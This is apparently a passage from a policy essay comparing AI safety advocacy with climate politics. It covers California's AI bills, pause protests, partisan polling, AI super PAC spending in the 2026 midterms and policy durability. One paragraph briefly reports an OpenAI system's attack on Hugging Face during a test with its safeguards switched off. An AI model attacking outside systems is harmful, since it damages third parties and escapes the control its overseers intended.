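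California's AI legislation shows what insiders can achieve and what they may have to give up. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which applied to models that cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it covered only the largest models and might give people a false sense of security. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report helped shape SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto.

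SB 53 kept the failed bill's safety plans and whistleblower protections but dropped its audits and shutdown requirement. The failed bill may have made its successor look moderate, a kind of radical flank effect, or the companies' opposition may have worked and advocates settled for less. There is no way to tell which explanation is right from a single state with a single governor.

Skocpol's point about companies that back both sides also applies to AI. Before Greg Brockman joined Sam Altman in November 2026 in proposing shared limits on AI's abilities, he had helped fund a political network that supports candidates friendly to the industry. The proposal may still be sincere, but if a bargain over limits fails, Brockman has another way to protect OpenAI's interests, while a safety group that has staked its reputation on the bargain may have no other way to protect its own.

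### Marches, hunger strikes and an attack

The outside campaign is young and small. PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants an international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced AI. It has groups in more than 15 countries and forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI is more confrontational, and some of its members have been arrested for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In 2025 activists in the San Francisco area, London and India went on hunger strike, but the companies continued their work. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London office because he thought a one-day protest was too easy to ignore.

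In March 2026, Trazzi organised a march in San Francisco that asked AI companies to promise to pause if all the others did too. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended. PauseAI's largest protest, in London, drew about 300 people. By comparison, about 300,000 people in Germany took part in the first global climate strike day.

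Open letters have attracted far more people than marches because signing one takes less effort. A 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it can be safe collected over 100,000 signatures. The employees' letter of July 2026 had far fewer, but the companies need the people who signed it. Employees can also refuse to work. In 2018, after thousands of Google's staff protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, the company decided not to renew the contract. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI by going on strike in 2023. Both groups could disrupt their employers' business directly, whereas the marchers have to persuade someone else to do so.

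Violence has become a problem for the movement. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist linked to Stop AI. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Many social media users with no connection to AI safety applauded the attack, which suggests that the existing groups neither represent nor control some of the public anger about AI.

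### Should there be a mass movement?

PauseAI argues that, without public pressure, politicians who accept its argument still have no reason to act. A member of the European Parliament told the group that she agreed with it but needed more public support. If thousands of voters wrote to her regularly, an expert briefing might lead to a vote. PauseAI therefore wants to organise these voters before a crisis creates an opportunity, and to give them one simple demand.

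Social Change Lab thinks movements need grievances, triggering events, leaders with a clear story, resources and political openings. It finds that grievances about AI exist but are scattered. Screenwriters, people fighting data centres and researchers who fear extinction have little contact with one another. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab says climate groups could use very different tactics because they agreed on one goal, limiting warming. She doubts that groups worried about AI share such a goal.

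Some organisers would start with what people already worry about. Alex McCoy, who works on building a left-wing coalition at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that fear of extinction won't bring hundreds of people to a protest, but worries about jobs, surveillance and children might. *Notes from the other existential risk* gives similar advice based on the climate movement's experience.

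In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that a movement would do more harm than good. Useful AI policies change quickly, but people who join a movement around a demand tend to see any change to it as betrayal. A movement built a few years ago might still be campaigning for a limit of 10^25 operations. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but no such number shows whether the risk of extinction has fallen. More popular causes, such as hostility to big technology companies, would take over the movement as it drifted.

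Leicht also fears that AI safety could lose the support it already has. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, partly because senators believed that the public opposition was genuine. If donors interested in AI safety had organised that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as fake. And when protesters behave badly, opponents will blame think tanks and researchers who share the protesters' funders. Leicht prefers separate groups with narrow concerns, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse.

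Demands can become outdated, as the exemption for smaller models in California's SB 27 shows. But this is a better argument against asking for a particular threshold than against asking for a treaty, since negotiators would have to settle a treaty's details anyway. Capture is a greater danger for the kind of coalition McCoy wants, because a union that joins to protect jobs could reasonably accept a deal on jobs and leave.

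The radical flank research partly supports Leicht's last point. Moderates seem to gain only when people can tell them apart from the radicals. Friends of the Earth had been campaigning in Britain for half a century when Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, so people already knew what it stood for. Few voters could name an AI safety group, and many would probably first hear of such groups through news of an attack. That makes it easier for opponents to treat them all alike, whether or not anyone tries to build a movement. An organisation already known for peaceful protest could at least defend itself, and Leicht's argument doesn't fully answer this reason for building one.

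### Waiting for a crisis

The climate record gives little support to advocates who expect a disaster to force governments to act. *Notes* lists Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the floods in Pakistan in 2022 and this year's European heatwaves, none of which brought change on the scale of the problem. A disaster can even make a law harder to pass. In April 2010, senators were trying to win votes for a climate bill with concessions to oil states when a BP oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, making those concessions much harder to offer.

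Skocpol says in Grist that severe weather events are "not self-interpreting". People who already worry about warming see a hurricane as a sign of it, while others repair the damage and carry on. The philosopher Roman Krznaric, whom *Notes* cites, argues that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement, and ideas ready to replace the old arrangements, all at the same time.

Germany's response to the Fukushima nuclear accident fits this well. Within months of the accident in March 2011, its government decided to close all the country's reactors by 2022. An anti-nuclear movement had existed there for decades, and an earlier government had already planned to phase them out. The financial crisis of 2008 fits less well. Congress passed a major banking law in July 2010, the same month that the climate bill failed and more than a year before the Occupy Wall Street protests began. A disruptive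 movement may therefore help without being necessary. The theory is also hard to disprove, because after any failure one can say that the movement was too weak.

For AI, the closest thing to a test so far is the OpenAI system's attack on Hugging Face. *Notes* describes a familiar sequence in which shock was followed by the reply that this was only a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off, and then attention moved to other news. The essay concludes that AI policy has plenty of ideas and lacks only a movement.

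By December the political response had gone further than that account suggests. Amodei's call for a slowdown, the American and Chinese plan for an incident channel, and the bills to limit the pace of development all came after the attack. Nearly all of this came from company leaders and officials, without large protests. But the limits are still only proposals. Amodei also had other reasons for his call, so the attack may explain only part of the response.

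AI incidents are better than hurricanes at spurring action in one respect, because investigators can often establish from computer records which system caused the damage, whereas climate scientists can usually estimate only how much warming contributed to a storm. But companies hold most of those records, so the public may not learn what happened until a company chooses to publish them or a law like SB 53 requires a report.

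## Party politics, industry opposition and policies that last

A law like SB 53 lasts only while enough politicians want to keep it. American climate policy has swung back and forth for decades because one party mostly supports it and the other mostly opposes it. Industry lobbying has made climate policies harder to pass, and those that survived a change of government usually had defenders in both parties. AI policy is newer, and neither party has fully settled on a position.

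### How environmentalism became partisan

Environmental protection once had broad support in both American parties. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, signed amendments to the Clean Air Act that had passed the Senate by 89 votes to 10. Gallup found in 1991 that 78% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats called themselves environmentalists. By 2016 those shares had fallen to 27% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats.

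Jeffrey Heninger's *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* (AI Impacts, 2024) draws lessons for AI safety advocates from the partisan split over climate change in the United States. Heninger argues that the split was avoidable and came partly from environmentalists' own choices. They allied themselves with Al Gore, then a rising Democrat, without also courting rising Republicans. The Clinton administration then lost fights over two flawed proposals, which gave Republicans something to campaign against. The 1993 "BTU tax" would have taxed energy instead of greenhouse gases and exempted favoured industries, and the Kyoto Protocol had no chance in the Senate.

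Environmental groups also took up other liberal causes and began reliably endorsing one party, which Heninger calls mission creep. They shifted their attention from local problems, such as smog in Los Angeles, to climate change, a global one. Unlikely allies often work together on local problems. Heninger thinks the groups gave up on the right too early, since even in 1995 only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate scepticism.

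Heninger puts more blame on fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks than on environmentalists, but concentrates on what a movement can control. Heninger advises AI safety advocates to find allies in both parties, avoid losing fights over badly drafted bills and stay out of unrelated disputes. In Heninger's view, AI safety is where climate campaigning was in the 1980s. Polls show that many people doubt AI will be good for society and like the idea of regulating it, but most are still unsure what to think. Heninger adds that drawing too many lessons from one case is risky.

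A critical reviewer of Heninger's longer report on this history disputes its method, which is to rule out other explanations one at a time and accept the one that is left. The reviewer considers this a weak way to explain a complicated historical change. The reviewer also finds little evidence in the report that Republicans would have worked with environmentalists in the early 1990s, or that environmental groups, rather than Gore and Clinton, made the choices that mattered. Heninger also doesn't say what the groups should have done instead, according to the reviewer, who thinks they could not have created a Republican counterpart to Al Gore.

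The reviewer suggests instead that the parties may have been bound to divide once serious proposals threatened fossil fuel companies' profits, because environmentalists and the companies were both powerful and had opposite interests. Without Gore, perhaps neither party would have supported strong action. Gore nearly won the presidency in 2000, so the alliance may have been a sensible gamble that failed.

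Heninger's best evidence that the split was avoidable is that climate policy is less partisan in parts of Europe and East Asia. But agreement between parties can break down there too. Only a handful of British MPs voted against the Climate Change Act in 2008, and in October 2025 the Conservative leader promised to repeal it. The Act had still gone seventeen years without serious opposition from a major party, which is a long time for a climate law.

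If Heninger is right, AI safety groups can keep support in both parties by choosing allies carefully. If the reviewer is right, the parties will divide when a bill could cost AI companies a lot of money, whoever the safety groups' allies are. Seeking allies in both parties takes little effort either way, but it would be a mistake to count on it to prevent a split.

### American opinion on AI by party

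Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. In 2021, 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share of Republicans was about 15 points higher (Tech Brew, *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*, 2025). By June 2025 the two parties were almost level, at 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans (Anderson and Bishop, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 2025). A year later, 52% of all adults were more concerned than excited (Park, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026).

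Most people in both parties now want more regulation of AI. The figures below come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Millman's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026).

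| View, and when people gave it in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI, February–March (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| The same question, June–July (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI is developing too fast, September (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI needs more regulation, October (Navigator Research) | 74% | 61% | 13 |
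| Government is doing too little to regulate AI, October (Millman) | 86% | 68% | 18 |

These gaps are much smaller than the partisan gap on climate change. In a Pew poll in early 2020, 78% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans thought climate change should be a top priority for the president and Congress.

The Annenberg survey is the best test of whether opinion is dividing, because mostly the same people answered the same questions about four months apart. The gap between the parties on regulation hardly changed. Opposition to a new data centre nearby rose in both parties, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. But four months is a short time, and changes of two or three points in a gap are well within the margin of error.

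Opinion has shifted more on whom to trust. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. By February 2026, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. Trump replacing Biden is the obvious explanation, but it may not be the only one, because the parties have also diverged on AI companies. They used to distrust the companies equally, but now 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans have little or no confidence in them to behave responsibly.

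Views of particular companies are also dividing along party lines. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. For Anthropic, which had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the gap was only 1 point.

Fear of falling behind China could turn these differences into a dispute about policy. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a September poll in which 63% of people saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead. One party could therefore win support by emphasizing safety, and another by emphasizing the race with China.

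The public doesn't clearly favor either party on AI yet. Labow reports that in September 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in another poll that month, while Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reports a significant Democratic lead in a third. According to Navigator Research, the share of people who put AI among their top five issues rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October, but 61% chose inflation. Many people have probably not thought hard about AI policy and might still follow their party's leaders once those leaders take clear sides.

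### What fossil fuel companies knew and did

In 2023 Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared global warming forecasts that Exxon's scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate, depending on the test. On average they predicted about 0.2°C of warming a decade, which was close to the actual rate. They were as good as the forecasts of academic and government scientists. Exxon's scientists also correctly dismissed a coming ice age.

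In public, Exxon stressed how uncertain the science was. In 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil conference in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier. Exxon's researchers published many of their climate results in journals, so the company had no secret knowledge that would have changed the science. But its public doubts, which its own scientists' work did not support, gave politicians a reason to wait.

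Companies can also stop a law without disputing the science. A 2019 study by Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated that lobbying cut the 2009–10 climate bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%. They used prices from an online market, where people bet on whether Congress would pass a cap-and-trade law, to estimate the probability each day. They then compared changes in that probability with changes in companies' share prices. For example, if the probability falls by 10 percentage points and a coal company's shares rise by 1% more than the rest of the stock market would explain, investors seem to think the law would cost the company about 10% of its value.

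Meng and Rode used this method to estimate which of hundreds of companies expected to gain and which expected to lose. They combined the results with lobbying records in a model where each side's spending shifts the odds. Companies and other groups had spent more than $700 million on lobbying. Each dollar shifted the odds more when it came from companies that expected to lose than from those that expected to gain. The 13-point drop amounted to about $60 billion in expected climate damage.

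The share prices are good evidence of who stood to lose. The 13-point estimate is less certain because it depends on the model and on a fairly small betting market, and nobody can observe how the bill would have done without lobbyists. Still, even if lobbying shifts the odds by only a few points, it can be well worth the money for a company that expects to lose a tenth of its value.

### AI companies on both sides

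AI companies have been much more open about the dangers of their products than Exxon was. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The same month Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, co-wrote a proposal for an international agency to inspect the most advanced systems. Safety advocates can therefore quote the companies themselves, whereas climate campaigners spent decades answering doubts that the fossil fuel industry had deliberately spread.

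Brockman and his wife have since become two of the largest donors to Leading the Future, a network of *super PACs*, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections but can't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the network wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Andreessen has publicly dismissed fears of extinction, so his donation is at least consistent with his views. Someone can fear AI and still prefer one national law to fifty state laws, as Brockman could argue, but the network has fought candidates who want strong rules at either level.

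A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Some companies also backed the 2009 climate bill, but no leading oil company paid to defeat politicians who opposed climate laws. If the AI industry stays divided, it will find it harder to block a law. But opponents can portray any law that Anthropic supports as a gift to Anthropic, as David Sacks already does.

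### The 2026 midterm elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the November 2026 elections, according to Stan. They spent most of it before the general election. The two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to close general election races. The table shows some of the close races.

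| Race | AI groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican | Evans lost |
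| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, a Republican, in the primary | Marques lost the general election |

In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), Molly White counted twelve competitive races that had been decided by the morning after the election. The side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of them. Much of that money came from the cryptocurrency industry, including $64 million in one Ohio race, so the count is weak evidence about AI money alone. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

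Leading the Future targeted Bores as a warning to other politicians because he had co-written New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and was no friendlier to the network.

Anger at data centres was easier to see. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that this anger helped the Democrats win control of Congress. *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) instead attributes the results to Trump's agenda, the Iran war and rising costs.

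Zimmermann's explanation probably accounts for more of the result, because Republicans lost in many places where AI was a minor issue, and Republicans backed by either AI network mostly lost too. A fair test would compare the Republicans these networks backed with similar Republicans who got no AI money. The ballot measures are much better evidence of what voters think about data centres, since no candidate's party was on the ballot. They are weaker evidence about AI safety, because people can oppose a data centre over its noise and their electricity bills, and the company may build it somewhere else.

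Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although several of its own candidates lost. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how industry groups can still present such a year as a success. Fairshake, the crypto network that was the model for Leading the Future, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

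Politicians in safe seats may still be grateful for Leading the Future's money, and others may fear that the group will target them as it did Bores. But the group started with about $100 million and ended with just over $20 million, and the national rulebook it wants has already met resistance. In 2025 Congress dropped a proposed ban on state AI laws, which GovTech notes would have lasted ten years. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, so the new Congress will need Republican votes or his agreement to pass any AI law.

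### How a policy creates its own defenders

Once a law passes, the people it helps can become its strongest defenders. Political scientists call this *policy feedback*. Suppose a subsidy costs $3 billion a year and goes to thirty factories. Each of 150 million taxpayers pays $20, too little for most of them to notice, while each factory gets $100 million and will hire lobbyists to keep it. Germany's guaranteed prices for solar power gained defenders this way, because many households and farmers earned money from panels on their roofs.

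A policy can create opponents in the same way. Australia introduced a carbon price in July 2012, and voters blamed it for higher electricity bills. The opposition campaigned to "axe the tax", won the next election and repealed the carbon price in July 2014. The benefit of a cooler climate would have been shared by everyone and come mostly decades later, so few people felt they were losing anything by the repeal.

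### The Inflation Reduction Act

The designers of the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, had this in mind. The law relied mostly on tax credits for people and companies that bought or made clean technology, and was initially estimated to cost about $370 billion over ten years. It passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50, with no Republican votes, and President Biden signed it in August 2022.

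Republican areas got most of the new factories. By one count in 2024, about 85% of the private investment announced since the law passed was going to districts with a Republican in the House. Supporters hoped these members would protect the credits, and in March 2025 twenty-one of them signed a letter asking their party to do so.

Congress nevertheless cut the law heavily. Trump's budget law of July 2025 ended or shortened the credits, saving roughly $500 billion over ten years to help pay for tax cuts.

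| Tax credit | What happened in 2025 | Main defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Ended in September 2025 | Carmakers |
| Rooftop solar panels | Ended in December 2025 | Installers and homeowners |
| Wind and solar farms | Projects had to begin construction by July 2026 or be running by the end of 2027 | Developers and some Republican senators |
| Grid batteries, nuclear and geothermal power | Mostly kept for projects begun by 2033 | Power companies and politicians in both parties |
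| Making batteries and solar panels | Mostly kept, with limits on Chinese involvement | Factory owners and their members of Congress |
| Capturing CO2 | Kept, and raised for some uses | Oil and ethanol companies |
| Cleaner fuels | Extended by two years, to 2029 | Farmers and fuel producers |

The House passed the final bill by 218 votes to 214, so it would have failed if two more Republicans had voted against it. Almost all the members who had signed the letter voted for the bill. They wanted to keep the credits but cared more about lower taxes and good relations with Trump. The investment gave them a reason to bargain over details, and senators from windy states such as Iowa secured an extra year for wind and solar developers to start building.

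Some of the surviving credits had powerful supporters before 2022, which makes their survival weaker evidence for policy feedback. The credit for capturing CO2 dates from 2008, and Congress expanded it with votes from both parties in 2018. Oil companies would have defended it even without Biden's 2022 law. The credit for making batteries and solar panels is a better test, because the 2022 law created it. It survived largely intact, and the factories that depend on it are mostly in Republican districts.

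The credits that ended first went to scattered buyers. Someone who planned to buy an electric car in 2027 probably didn't know in 2025 that they were about to lose $7,500, and had no organisation to tell them. Many of the promised factories also hadn't opened when Congress voted, so their future workers had no jobs to protect. By contrast, when Republicans tried to repeal President Obama's health reform in 2017, it was seven years old and millions of people had insurance through it. The repeal failed in the Senate by one vote.

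Charges fared worse than subsidies. The 2022 law also put a fee on methane leaks from large oil and gas facilities, but Congress postponed it to 2034 before any company had paid.

### The cancelled AI order

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had even less protection. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, and Trump needed only his signature to do so. He signed the repeal on his first day in office, less than fifteen months after Biden issued the order. Its reporting rule gave developers nothing they would lobby to keep, and most of the public had never heard of it.

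The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up at the same time, survived under the Trump administration, which renamed it CAISI and put less emphasis on safety and more on security and competition. The institute had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it could help companies check for dangers they lack the clearance to test fully themselves, such as knowledge useful for nuclear weapons. It was therefore useful to companies despite its critics, though a government that worries about China also has its own reasons to want such tests.

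Parts of the policy later came back in a weaker form. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit models for a security review. In a poll that month, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported a formal review process, according to the Star-Telegram. Similar public support did not keep Biden's order in place, perhaps because few voters would change their vote over it.

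### Which AI policies would find defenders

The two American cases suggest that an AI policy would need organised beneficiaries who gain something soon and who matter to politicians in both parties.

Mandatory outside testing might meet these conditions. After the Enron scandal, a 2002 law made American companies pay auditors to check their financial controls. Many companies complained about the cost, but accounting firms earned steady fees from it, and Congress has since relaxed the rule mainly for smaller companies. AI testing firms would defend a similar law. But they would also defend tests that were no longer useful, as American corn growers still defend ethanol rules whose benefit to the climate is doubtful.

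Companies that have already paid to comply with regulation can come to support it. In 2019, while the Trump administration was weakening national fuel economy standards, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter ones. General Motors and Toyota sided with the administration. An AI developer that already publishes safety frameworks under California's SB 53 might likewise want Congress to make its rivals do the same, but it would have much less reason to support a limit on how fast it develops AI.

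Some popular policies would give people a reason to oppose limits on AI. If a public fund paid every citizen a share of AI profits, as Alaska does with oil money, people would fight to keep the payments, and many would oppose any pause in AI development that reduced them. Towns that relied on taxes from data centres would have the same interest. Alaska's payments have lasted since 1982, but they have not made Alaskans more willing to leave oil in the ground.

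Adaptation has an advantage here because its beneficiaries can see what they gain. A hospital that gets a yearly grant to defend its network has a reason to lobby for the next one, and every member of Congress has hospitals in their district. A limit on training dangerous models might save far more lives, but the people it saved wouldn't know it had saved them. Advocates could put such a limit in the same law as something with visible beneficiaries, such as rules protecting children from harmful chatbots, which parents' groups would defend. Heninger's warning about mission creep applies to combining causes in this way, although child safety is less likely than most causes to drive one party away.

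Such defenders need time to organise. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in the spring of 2027, most of its rules would take effect after an 18-month delay, in the autumn of 2028, just before the next presidential election. A new president could not cancel the law by signing an order, as Trump did with Biden's order, but hardly anyone would depend on it yet.
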